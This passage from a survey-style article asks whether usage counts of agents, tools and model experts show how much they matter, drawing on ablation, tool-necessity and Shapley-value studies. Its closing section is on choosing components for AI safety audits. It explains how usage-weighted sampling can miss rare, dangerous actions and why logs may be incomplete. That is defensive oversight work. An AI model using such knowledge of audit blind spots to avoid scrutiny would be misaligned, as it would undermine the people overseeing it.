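Chen and colleagues call B a bias because they want to measure a message's value relative to others the same agent might have written. By that standard, the good plan is worth +0.1 and the poor one −0.1. Comparing both with an empty message instead gives +0.3 and +0.1, so the poor plan looks helpful. The order of the two plans is still correct because both values rise by 0.2, but comparisons between agents can go wrong because each agent has its own B.

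If we want to know whether the team needs the planner at all, B is the answer rather than an error. But as with replacing an attention head's output with zeros, B can include some harm from the unusual input. If the agents never read the missing message, there is no shift and B is zero.

Chen and colleagues' own method, C3, resembles resample ablation. It goes back to just before a message, replaces it with another that the same agent might have written, and lets the rest of the team finish. In a two-agent team solving mathematics problems, C3 ranked alternative messages using four continuations per message. These rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations, while two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A model trained to predict the value of each message reached only 0.29, which is further evidence that running an alternative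 is more reliable than predicting its value.

They also applied C3 to chains of different lengths, where each agent runs once and call counts therefore cannot distinguish them. They split the continuations into two halves and compared the rankings of the first agent's alternative messages from each half. The rankings were similar in the two-agent chain, with a correlation of 0.64, but in a ten-agent chain the correlation was 0.01. Random noise had roughly doubled, but the correlation fell mainly because the alternatives hardly differed in value, with a variance of 0.003 instead of 0.077. The wording of the first message therefore barely affected the result in the longer chain. The first agent always wrote something in this test, so the longer chain might still have failed without that agent.

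These calculations are exact, apart from random sampling error, only if the trace records everything that affects what happens next or the experimenter can redraw the missing random parts. If an agent has sent an email or changed a live database, restoring the text does not undo that action, so a rerun may give misleading results.

### Workflows that call every agent

Many agent teams call their members in a fixed sequence, so their call counts reflect the developer's design. MetaGPT, a framework modelled on a software company, calls each of its five roles once per task. On HumanEval, Ghosh and colleagues' orchestrator chose among the same five roles and averaged 1.44 calls per problem. It solved 87.1 percent of the problems, compared with 85.9 percent for MetaGPT. Most of MetaGPT's calls were probably unnecessary for these short problems, although the two systems differ in more than the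 number of calls.

In *PublicAgent*, Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) tested a fixed sequence of agents by removing agents from it. Their system answers questions about public data, such as which area in Washington has the most electric cars. One agent clarifies the question, a second finds a dataset, a third analyses it by writing and running code, and a fourth writes the report. Each agent would appear in a log once per question unless it was retried, and a retry may indicate trouble rather than importance.

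Montazeri and colleagues removed one agent at a time and had the orchestrator do that agent's work. A judge model then compared the resulting report with the full team's report on factual consistency, completeness, relevance and coherence. They did this for 50 questions with five models running the team. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the full team won, averaged over the four criteria. A value of 50 would mean the removed agent made no difference.

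| Model running the team | No dataset search agent | No analysis agent | No clarification agent | No report agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.5 | 91.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 95.5 | 95.0 | 96.0 | no result |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.1 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0 | 88.4 | 82.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 85.0 | 70.5 | 67.4 | 55.0 |

The report agent made almost no difference when the team used GPT-4o Mini but won nearly every comparison when it used GPT-OSS-120B, although the agent had the same place in the sequence both times. The same role can matter much more to one team than to another, even though their call logs would look alike.

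A win rate shows how often a report was worse, but not by how much. Montazeri and colleagues found that removing the search or analysis agent often left the team with no meaningful output, while removing either of the other two usually made the report less detailed or less consistent. With GPT-OSS-120B, all four removals look about equally serious in the table, even though an empty report is worse than a poorly organised one. Montazeri and colleagues report 243 to 280 complete failures, but each removal produced at most 250 reports, so this count probably includes several judgments of the same report.

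The judge's instructions also favoured the full team. They defined completeness partly by how well a report covered the clarification of the question, the source of the data and the analysis, and three of the removed agents did these jobs. The orchestrator took over the job of each removed agent, so the test measures what a specialist adds beyond the orchestrator's own work. A low win rate therefore does not show that the job is unnecessary.

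In Montazeri and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o Mini, the full team won 42 percent of the comparisons on factual consistency against the team without an analysis agent. Ties count as half a win, so a rate below 50 percent means that the judge rated the reports written without the agent as more consistent on average. The paper misreads this result as evidence that GPT-4o Mini relies on that agent most for its facts.

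Agents that debate a question also send similar numbers of messages but differ in influence. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) models the outcome of a debate as a weighted average of the agents' first opinions. The weights vary by question, often favour one or a few agents, and depend mainly on each agent's confidence relative to the others. If an agent is confident but wrong, the team may do worse than a simple average would. An agent's influence also doesn't prove that the team depends on it, because the others might have reached the same answer without it.

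### A medical team judged on accuracy and ethics

How agents rank also depends on how success is measured, as Lu and colleagues showed with MDTeamGPT, a medical consulting system that runs on GPT-5-mini. A triage agent assigns the case to specialists, who discuss it over several rounds while a lead physician summarises their views. A reasoning reviewer extracts and stores the doctors' reasoning for future cases, and a safety reviewer filters out harmful or unethical advice.

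They ran each role in turn on Qwen 3.5 27B, leaving the rest of the team unchanged. They measured diagnostic accuracy on 100 exam questions from MedQA, and ethics on 100 multiple-choice and 100 open-ended questions from MedEthicsQA. A judge model marked the open-ended answers.

The agents ranked in nearly opposite orders on accuracy and ethics. Changing the specialists' model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain for any role. Changing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08, so GPT-5-mini was the better choice for that role on both measures.

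Lu and colleagues then changed the model for the three roles where GPT-5-mini seemed to lower the ethics score and add little to accuracy: the specialists, the triage agent and the reasoning reviewer. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and diagnostic accuracy stayed the same. When they instead removed three agents, chosen by their ethics scores, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points and accuracy fell slightly. The improvement therefore came from changing the model in those roles and doesn't show that the roles themselves were harmful.

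These changes are small. A change of 0.01 on 100 questions is one question, and 4 points on 200 ethics questions is eight. Lu and colleagues describe only one sample of questions for each benchmark, so they probably measured the improvement on the same questions they had used to choose the roles, which would make it look larger than it is. A different replacement model might also have changed the ranking of agents, as it did in a separate test on PlanCraft, especially among the less important agents.

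The audit makes one comparison with usage, through a baseline that removes agents according to how many tokens they use. Lu and colleagues plot its results but do not discuss them. Their other comparisons are between methods of intervention, so *Agents That Matter* offers little direct evidence on whether agents that use more tokens contribute more. But a token count gives only one ranking of the medical team's agents, which could not have matched the rankings for both accuracy and ethics, because those were nearly the reverse of each other.

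## Tool calls and what an agent needs from a tool

Developers can also count and remove the tools of an agent that works alone. One call can matter more than dozens of others, as in the earlier example of the file reader. Many calls may contribute nothing because the agent didn't use the result, requested information it already had, or repeated a search that had just failed.

### Calls the agent did not need

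Whether a model needs a tool depends on what it can do alone. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a model on a given question unless all ten of its answers were right. They then offered the models a calculator on 4,000 arithmetic problems and recorded when the models called it.

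| Model | Problems with a call | Share of those that needed no tool | Call rate when necessary | Call rate when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,964 | 78% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 734 | 66% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 754 | 44% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,126 | 53% | 25% | 31% |

Three of the models called the calculator more often when they needed it, so their usage gave some indication of need. Llama-3.2-3B called it less often when it needed it. Comparing counts between models would be even more misleading, because Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator for 52 percent of the problems and Qwen3-8B for only 14 percent, yet Qwen3-8B called it on 1.7 times as many problems. However, a model counts as needing the calculator even for a problem it solves without it nine times out of ten.

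*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks that most models can solve without tools. When told that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, it made about half a call fewer per easy task, and its accuracy rose slightly. The same instruction hurt Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones for each call it saved per task. Some calls that looked wasteful given the difficulty of the task were evidently useful to the weaker model.

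A task's difficulty can affect the number of tool calls a little or a lot. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 0.93 calls on simple problems, at most 0.15 fewer than on complex ones. In web research, hard questions seem to take much more searching. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), runs with over 40 rounds of tool calls succeeded only 17.5 percent of the time.

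The number of calls also depends on how much work an agent puts into each one. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) describes an audit of 32 receipts that four models all completed correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and used 14 calls in total. GPT-6.1 Terra read each receipt separately and used 50. Kimi-K3.1-Pro used 73 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 85.

Liu and colleagues tested 27 models on 191 tasks, for which people listed the facts and intermediate results that a solver might need. They credited a tool call if it was the first to produce one of these, or if it helped set up such a call. In successful runs, the average share of credited calls was 22 to 61 percent, depending on the model, on tasks that required working out a strategy, and 37 to 82 percent on routine tasks. The remaining calls were repeats, errors or unrelated work. These shares are approximate,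 since the lists may omit useful exploration, and a credited call may have returned a fact that the agent never used.

### Habit and persistence

An agent's choice to call a tool can depend on details unrelated to the task. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) asked a DeepSeek model to open a simulated door. The instructions already listed which key worked, and an optional inspection tool could only repeat that information. The model inspected the key first in 14 of 48 sessions, but in none of 48 when the task came after an unrelated exchange in which the user remarked that penguins are birds. It opened the door in every session.

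In a separate test with two working keys, the model inspected a key first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool came first in the menu, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool came first. Yin tested one model on a very simple task, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other agents. But the results show that a tool's call count can change a lot even when the agent doesn't need the tool.

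Agents may also keep calling a tool after recognising that it has failed. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) broke a search tool so that it returned paragraphs about other questions. The models whose judgments they recorded called 97 to 100 percent of these results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

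For the smaller models, the number of calls depended mostly on how many they were allowed. When they were told their budget was twice as large, they made about twice as many calls to the broken tool without solving more questions.

Zhang and colleagues also offered a working backup search. By the fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to it on only 17 percent of questions, and the model's success rate was 0.05, compared with 0.50 when the main search worked. In a log of these runs, the broken tool would rank well above the backup by number of calls, even though the backup could have supplied what the agent was looking for.

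### Results that do not change the answer

To find out whether an agent uses a tool's result, researchers can replace the result and leave the call in place. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, did this with models that zoom in on parts of an image before answering a multiple-choice question. Let g be the probability of the right option minus that of the most likely wrong option. The value of a result is then

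VEG = g(after the real crop) − g(after an irrelevant crop),

where VEG stands for visual evidence gain and the irrelevant crop comes from elsewhere in the same image.

For a model called DeepEyes, real crops raised g by 0.412 on average and irrelevant crops raised it by 0.359, so most of the gain came from making a call, whatever it returned. The content of the crop changed g by less than 0.01 in 81 percent of DeepEyes's calls, 56 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 29 percent of Mini-o3's. For Qwen3-VL-8B, g was already above 0.95 before 64 percent of calls, so those calls could raise it only slightly.

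Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy on a visual search benchmark without the tool, and with every crop replaced by an irrelevant one.

| Model | With the tool | Without the tool | With irrelevant crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy thus falls by 7 points or by 61, depending on what replaces the tool. The choice between zeros and averages matters in a similar way when replacing a component inside a network. Given irrelevant crops, Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3 often detected the mismatch and kept calling the tool until they reached the limit. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A developer deciding whether to remove the tool should look at the accuracy without it, while the last column is more relevant to the risk that the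 tool malfunctions.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu et al., 2026) studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that write and run code to process images and do calculations. It found that at least one of two systems without tools also solved 96 percent of the problems Thyme solved with tools, and 93 percent of those DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. This comparison allows two chances to solve each problem without tools, one of them with a separately trained model.

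A cleaner comparison tests the same agent with and without its tools. On problems where DeepEyesV2 had called a tool, having tools corrected 9.3 percent of the answers and made 9.4 percent wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5 and 4.0 percent. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, but on balance the tools hardly helped.

Guo and colleagues then tested the call and its result separately. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepEyesV2 scored 52.2 percent normally, 48.0 percent when they blanked the results, and 40.2 percent when they kept the results but deleted the calls. Writing the code apparently helped more than running it, perhaps because the code served as a plan for the solution.

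A single result can still be decisive. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes tests on 43 cases in which three agents had to decide whether to act. Withholding one key record made them 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, although they still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the agent had called the tool that normally supplies it, so a reader could not tell from a log of calls alone that the record was missing.

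*TACO* (2026), a method for training agents, scores a tool call by having the model answer once before the call and once after it, then comparing the outcomes. The difference includes the effect of any extra reasoning after the call, so it doesn't isolate the value of the returned result.

### Tools that matter without a call

A tool can also affect an agent that never calls it, because the model still reads the tool's description. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2 percent of a set of questions without tools, but only 63.5 percent when they had a related tool that the questions did not require. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in just 7.8 percent of trials, yet it fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, so removing the tool would have greatly improved its results.

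A tool can also influence an agent that no longer uses it. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a visual agent that gradually stopped using its tools during training. It still scored about 1 point higher than an otherwise identical agent that never had access to tools and scored 58.1 percent. The difference is small, but early practice with the tools may have helped the agent learn to manage without them.

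Some benchmarks infer that an agent needs a tool from the fact that agents use it. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) labels a tool "critical" for a task if the successful runs of several different agents all include it. Agreement among agents is better evidence than how often one agent calls the tool, but the agents may share a habit of calling a tool they don't need. The rule also misses cases where a task requires at least one of two tools and different agents choose different ones.

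### Scoring tools by Shapley value

A more direct approach is to run the agent with different sets of tools and calculate a Shapley value for each tool. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, did this for GPT-4o-mini with up to eight tools, including a calculator, a stock-price service and Wikipedia search. If T is the full set of tools, the value of a subset S is

v(S) = similarity(answer with S, answer with T),

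where a separate model turns each answer into a vector and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Eight tools have 256 subsets. Horovicz always tests removing each tool alone and samples about half of the other subsets, which takes about 130 runs per question.

With four irrelevant tools added to three relevant ones, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones scored 0.07. The expected tool ranked first on six of seven questions. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring one.

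The removal test is partly circular, because the scores already reflect how removing each tool affects the same similarity measure. Similarity to the original answer also doesn't measure correctness, so a faulty tool that caused a wrong answer would get a high score, since removing it would change the answer. One test question was (5 + 6) × 3, which GPT-4o-mini should be able to solve without a calculator, yet the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. Horovicz does not compare the scores with call counts, which might have identified the same tools on such simple questions.

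Other researchers have measured how larger parts of an agent affect task success. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) tests every combination of original and alternative modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of tool use, planning, memory, reasoning and reflection with an 8-billion-parameter model. On questions that require combining facts, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 and planning −0.029, so adding planning lowered success on average. On 100 school mathematics problems, the agent with all five components scored 24 percent, while the best combination of three scored 43 percent. This method treats tool use as a single component, so it does not show which tools affected the results.

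### What a tool does and what it shows

Removing a tool can lower an agent's success even when the agent didn't need what the tool was built to do. For example, a file editor also displays the file, so an agent that loses the editor can no longer see the text. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, using an agent that answers questions by writing SQL database queries.

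The agent starts with business terms, such as "customer" or "monthly revenue", instead of the real names of the database's tables and columns. One tool lists these terms. A second, the translator, turns a structured request that uses them into SQL. A third runs the final query and ends the task. Khoeurn and colleagues forbade the agent to look up the real names directly, so it could see them only in the SQL the translator returned. The agent typically called the translator several times, read the names and then wrote the final query itself.

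They used 332 tasks from the Spider 2.0-Lite benchmark, 135 on SQLite databases and 197 on Google's BigQuery. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-27B and, on SQLite only, Qwen3.5-9B. There were six versions of the agent:

- the full agent (A);
- the full agent with an extra tool for reading the database's catalogue;
- an agent without the translator but with the whole database structure in its prompt;
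- an agent with a lookup tool that lists every column of a requested table in place of the translator;
- an agent with a lookup tool that returns only the real table and column behind each requested term (S);
- an agent without the translator or any replacement (C).

Gemini ran all six versions, and the Qwen models ran the full agent, the two lookup versions and the version with no replacement. Each ran three times, because about a fifth of the tasks changed outcome from one run to the next.

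If SR is the success rate, the effect of removing the translator splits into two parts:

SR(A) − SR(C) = [SR(A) − SR(S)] + [SR(S) − SR(C)].

The left side is the ordinary ablation result. The first bracket compares the translator with a lookup that shows the same names but writes no SQL, so it estimates the value of the translator's own operation. The second bracket is the value of seeing the names when there is no translator. The equation is true for any S because SR(S) cancels out, but its interpretation depends on whether the lookup gives the agent the same information as the translator.

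With Gemini on BigQuery, the full agent solved 64.8 percent of the tasks, the agent with the lookup 83.1 percent and the agent with neither 58.2 percent. Removing the translator therefore cost 6.6 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and someone who ran only that test might conclude that the translator hardly mattered. But

6.6 = (64.8 − 83.1) + (83.1 − 58.2) = −18.3 + 24.9.

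Seeing the real names helped a great deal, but getting them through the translator hurt almost as much. The table shows the same split for all eight settings, in percentage points. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Model and database | Effect of removal, A − C | Translator's operation, A − S | View of the names, S − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, SQLite | 3.2 | −8.4 | 11.6 |
| Gemini, BigQuery | 6.6 | −18.3 | 24.9 |
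| Qwen 27B, SQLite | 7.9 | −4.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 27B, BigQuery | 35.4 | −12.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 9B, SQLite | −1.2 | −5.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini, SQLite, renamed | 56.8 | −8.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 27B, SQLite, renamed | 32.6 | −13.3 | 45.9 |
| Qwen 9B, SQLite, renamed | 4.2 | −7.4 | 11.6 |

The last three rows show results after Khoeurn and colleagues replaced every table and column name with a meaningless code such as "c_06e4c". On the original SQLite databases, Gemini could often guess the real names from the vocabulary and solved 76.8 percent of the tasks without the translator or the lookup. After the renaming, it solved only 22.2 percent, mostly with the help of sample queries in the descriptions that still revealed the new names. The renaming barely affected the full agent, which fell from 80.0 to 79.0 percent, or the agent with the lookup, which fell from 88.4 to 87.4 percent.

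Judged by removal alone, the translator went from nearly irrelevant to indispensable, although translating itself lowered performance by 8.4 points both times. The lookup beat the translator in all eight settings, and the difference was significant in all but two, which were the two Qwen models on the original SQLite databases. The removal test correctly showed that the renamed agent depended on the translator, but the agent needed the names rather than the translation. A developer who kept the translator in the belief that the agent needed translation would have a slower and less accurate agent than one who replaced it with the lookup.

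### Why the translator did worse

On BigQuery, Gemini built on the translator's SQL in only about 10 of 197 final queries per run. The translator could join only directly linked tables and failed on about one in seven of the predefined business measures. One task asked which port in a US state was most often in the path of tropical storms. The translator never showed the agent the table of states, because it could not connect that table to the others, and the agent failed in all three runs. With the lookup, the agent got the names it needed in one call and wrote the query itself.

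Khoeurn and colleagues checked whether the lookup had an advantage because it gave Gemini more information than the translator did. Before its final query on BigQuery, Gemini had seen an average of 13.6 real columns with the translator and 13.7 with the lookup, including 92 and 95 percent, respectively, of the columns the correct query used. In a minority of runs, the translator had shown fewer of the necessary columns, often after a failed call. On the tasks where the researchers could check this, excluding those runs narrowed the gap only from 16.1 to 13.3 points.

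The split also depends on what other tools the agent has. When Gemini kept the translator but could also read the database's catalogue, its BigQuery score rose from 64.8 to 75.8 percent. That is only 2.4 points below the agent with the lookup that listed whole tables, but 7.3 points below the best version. The translator seems to do most of its harm when it is the agent's only way to inspect the database.

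The study cannot show how well usage tracked dependence, because it reports call counts only for Gemini on SQLite, with none for the renamed databases, and only as totals for all tools. The full agent made 4.0 calls per task, compared with 3.4 with the lookup and 2.3 with neither. If the full agent used one call to read the vocabulary and one to run its query, about two went to the translator.

All the results come from one agent and one kind of task. The lookup also changes the interface, including the prompt, the format of the results and the number of steps. Some of the translator's losses on SQLite came from badly formatted calls, and excluding them reduced its deficit from 8.4 to about 5.3 points. Shortening the instructions for both versions increased the deficit to 12.3 points. A translator that handled more queries might well have had a positive value. The method should carry over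 to other tools that both act and display something, such as web browsers and file editors, but Khoeurn and colleagues have not yet tested it on them.

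## Choosing which components a safety audit should watch

Safety auditors can check only a small fraction of what a large AI system does, so they may want to start with the most frequently used experts, tools or subagents. No published study appears to have tested this approach directly, for example by planting faults in a system and comparing how many different audits find. Arguments for and against it therefore rely on indirect evidence, sampling arithmetic, and the experience of industries that have long had to choose which parts to inspect.

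Published audit proposals don't simply recommend watching the busiest parts, but one comes close. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, estimate how well a new agent will perform from existing logs plus a limited number of test runs, called probes. They send the probes to situations that the agent will often enter but that the logs rarely cover. To choose them, they minimise

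Ψ = Σ d²/q, summed over all pairs of situation and action,

where d is the share of its time that the agent will spend on a pair, and q is that pair's share of the logs and probes combined. Ψ is 1 when the two shares match everywhere and grows when they differ. In simulations and a test with real driving logs, this gave more accurate estimates of performance than using the logs alone or choosing probes in other ways.

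The formula directs effort towards frequent situations. If the agent spends 10 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1 percent of the data, that pair adds 0.1²/0.001 = 10 to Ψ. A pair that takes 0.1 percent of the agent's time and is also underrepresented a hundredfold in the data adds only 0.1. This is sensible for estimating average performance, but Ψ doesn't include how much harm a situation could cause, and the error bounds of Li and colleagues assume the same limit on gains and losses in every situation. A rare situation therefore gets no extra probes even if its outcome would be disastrous.

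*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing whether researchers understand the work that AI produces for them. Auditors would select work that is important or novel, work that shows signs of too little human review, work from different teams, and work chosen at random. The paper does not list how often the work is used as a reason to select it.

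### What usage logs offer an auditor

A heavily used component has more chances to go wrong. Suppose two tools each fail on 1 percent of calls and each failure does the same harm. If an agent calls one tool 10,000 times a month and the other 10 times, the first fails about 100 times a month and the second about once in ten months. An auditor who fixes the first tool prevents nearly all the harm, and will see the fault within the first few hundred calls.

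Usage logs are also available when little else is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company can count and classify individual tool calls made by its customers' agents, but can't reliably link separate requests into one session or tell how an agent is built. An outside auditor may similarly have call records but no way to remove a component and rerun the system.

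Logs may be incomplete, so a tool with a low count may be poorly logged rather than rarely used. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that current monitoring tools give limited support for recording agents' intermediate steps and tool calls, and that most deployed agents therefore can't be audited with confidence.

### Rare actions and concentrated safety behaviour

High-stakes actions were rare in a sample of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic took from its public API. The company had its model Claude judge each call in context. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73 percent figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw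 human involvement where there was none.

An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. Most emails to customers, for example, are routine. Several of the riskiest groups of actions also appeared to be security tests rather than real work. But people were involved in some way in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and only 67 percent on highly complex ones, where the stakes might be higher.

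Anthropic's sampling method shows how a usage-weighted audit can miss rare but dangerous uses. Anthropic sampled by call, which gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and software engineering alone accounted for almost half of the calls. A coding agent that edits hundreds of files a day counts for far more than an agent that makes one payment a day. To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out groups of actions that came from too few customers, so an unusual and dangerous use could disappear from the results.

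Counting calls by tool can also hide rare actions. An agent may use the same command-line tool to list files a thousand times and to delete a database once. The tool would rank high in a usage log, but an auditor who read a random selection of its calls would mostly see file listings. For tools like this, counting by type of action makes more sense.

A small number of components may be responsible for much of a model's safety behaviour. *MASCing* (2026) summarises earlier studies that linked such behaviour to a few layers, attention heads, neurons or experts. We can't infer from their small number how often these components are active on ordinary text. *SAFEx* (2025) starts from activation counts in its search for safety-critical experts, but notes that the counts depend on the prompts in the sample. A count on encyclopedia text may therefore be uninformative about components that matter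 mainly for dangerous requests.

An auditor looking for safety problems needs to rank components by a safety measure, which a usage log doesn't contain. Two earlier findings support this. Super experts can affect a whole text by processing its first token, and ranking the agents in a medical team by accuracy gave nearly the opposite order from ranking them by ethics.

### How many samples an audit needs

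Suppose a model uses an expert on a share p of its tokens, and an auditor examines n token positions chosen independently at random. The probability that the sample includes at least one use of the expert is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model uses an expert at p = 0.1 percent of positions, an auditor who samples n = 200 positions has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 percent, chance of seeing that expert at work at least once. Engmann and colleagues sampled 200 positions for each of their tests. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs at least ln 0.05/ln 0.999, or about 3,000, positions. In general, an auditor needs about 3/p samples to be 95 percent sure of seeing something that happens with a small probability p.

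An auditor who sees a component used only once can miss a fault that occurs only sometimes. If the component goes wrong on 5 percent of its uses, the auditor needs 20 times as many random positions to see the fault as to see the component at all. Finding the component's uses in a log and checking only those takes much less work. The table gives the sample sizes for a 95 percent chance of success.

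| Share of positions that use the component | Random positions to see one use | Random positions to see one fault | Logged uses of the component to see one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 598 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,990 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,914 | 59 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 599,145 | 59 |

Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic to plan their audits. If researchers fail to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If the failure rate is 5 percent, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. They therefore recommend looking for warning signs when failures are likely to be rare, while still choosing some projects at random or by team so that auditors can follow trends.

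These numbers hold only if the samples are independent, and samples of text often aren't. A specialised expert may be active hundreds of times in one document and never in the next thousand. Three thousand positions from ten documents could then be little better than ten independent samples. An auditor should therefore take a few positions from each of many documents.

### Sampling by component

An auditor who samples by traffic picks positions or calls at random, so heavily used components make up most of the sample. Sampling by component instead means logging every use first, then checking the same number of uses for each component. For an agent with 40 tools, checking 59 calls to each takes 2,360 checks, however unevenly the agent uses them. For a large MoE model such as Marin, checking 59 uses of each of the 18,432 routed experts would take more than a million checks, so the auditor would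 have to group experts or choose a subset.

The auditor still needs usage counts to estimate how often the whole system fails. Suppose a search tool receives 99 percent of an agent's calls and fails on 2 percent of them, while a refund tool receives 1 percent and fails on 10 percent. The simple average of the two failure rates is 6 percent, but the share of all calls that fail is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 2.08%.

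An auditor can use Neyman allocation, a standard result in statistics, to decide how many checks each component gets. The most precise estimate of total harm comes from giving each component a share of the checks proportional to p × σ, where p is its share of the uses and σ is the standard deviation of the harm from one use. Suppose a refund tool accounts for 1 percent of uses and one other tool accounts for the rest. If the harm varies equally for both, the refund tool should get 1 percent of the checks. If it varies 1,000 times as much for refunds, p × σ is 10 for the refund tool and 0.99 for the other, so the refund tool should get 91 percent. Allocating checks by usage alone is right only when σ is about the same for every component. Auditors rarely know σ for harms that have not happened yet, so they have to estimate it from what the component could do.

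Sampling logs can't cover a component that the system has never used, and collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't help, which is why Li and colleagues add probes. If a component has been used 59 times without failing, an auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about 5 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the auditor would need about 30,000 uses without a failure, and an agent that restores a backup once a month will never reach that number.

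### How nuclear engineers rank parts

A nuclear reactor normally gets the electricity for its pumps and controls from outside the plant. Emergency diesel generators take over when that supply fails and otherwise run only during tests. Yet Dulik (1997), in *Use of Performance-Monitoring to Improve Reliability of Emergency Diesel Generators*, describes them as among the most important contributors to the risk of core damage.

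Engineers rank such parts by how much the risk of an accident depends on them. Let R be the expected number of core-damage accidents per year, calculated from a model of how failures combine. Three common measures for a part i are

Birnbaum importance = R(i failed) − R(i working),

risk achievement worth = R(i failed)/R, and

Fussell–Vesely importance = [R − R(i working)]/R.

Birnbaum importance is the extra risk from losing a part. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the current risk would rise without that part. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the current risk that would disappear if the part never failed.

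An invented plant shows how these work. It loses outside power once every 50 years, and either of its two generators can then keep it safe. Each generator fails 5 percent of the time, and if both fail, the core is damaged in one case out of ten. Generator failures therefore cause 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 accidents per year, or 5 per million years. All other causes add 10, so R is 15 per million years.

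With one generator out, R rises to 110 per million years. The generator's Birnbaum importance is 110 − 10 = 100 per million years, its risk achievement worth is 110/15 = 7.3, and its Fussell–Vesely importance is 5/15 = 0.33. By all three measures the generator matters a great deal, although the plant needs it only once in 50 years. How often the plant needs the generator affects R only in combination with what happens when the generator is unavailable.

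Real figures show the same pattern. Wood's *Summary of EDG protection trips bypass risk significance assessment* reports that a 2005 analysis put the average risk of core damage from a complete loss of alternating-current power at about 3 per million years of reactor operation. In *System Study* (2025), Ma calculated how likely the emergency power systems of 93 US reactors are to fail during a 24-hour emergency, and found that generators contributed more to the failures than any other group of parts.

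Ma's results also show why auditors shouldn't assume that backups fail independently. The average probability of failure was 0.30 percent where one of two generators has to work, 0.13 percent where one of three does, and 0.04 percent where one of four or more does. If generators were the only cause of failure and failed independently, the 0.30 percent figure would mean that each fails about 5.4 percent of the time. Three would then all fail in only 0.016 percent of emergencies, an eighth of the calculated 0.13 percent, and four in less than 0.001 percent. This comparison is rough because plants differ, but shared causes, such as a fault in the cooling system, evidently limit the benefit of adding generators.

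### The US safety-significance rule

US regulations let plant operators use such rankings to decide which parts need special treatment. The rule (10 CFR 50.69, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*) defines a safety-significant function as one whose loss could have a "significant adverse effect on defense-in-depth, safety margin, or risk". The definition does not include how often the plant uses a part.

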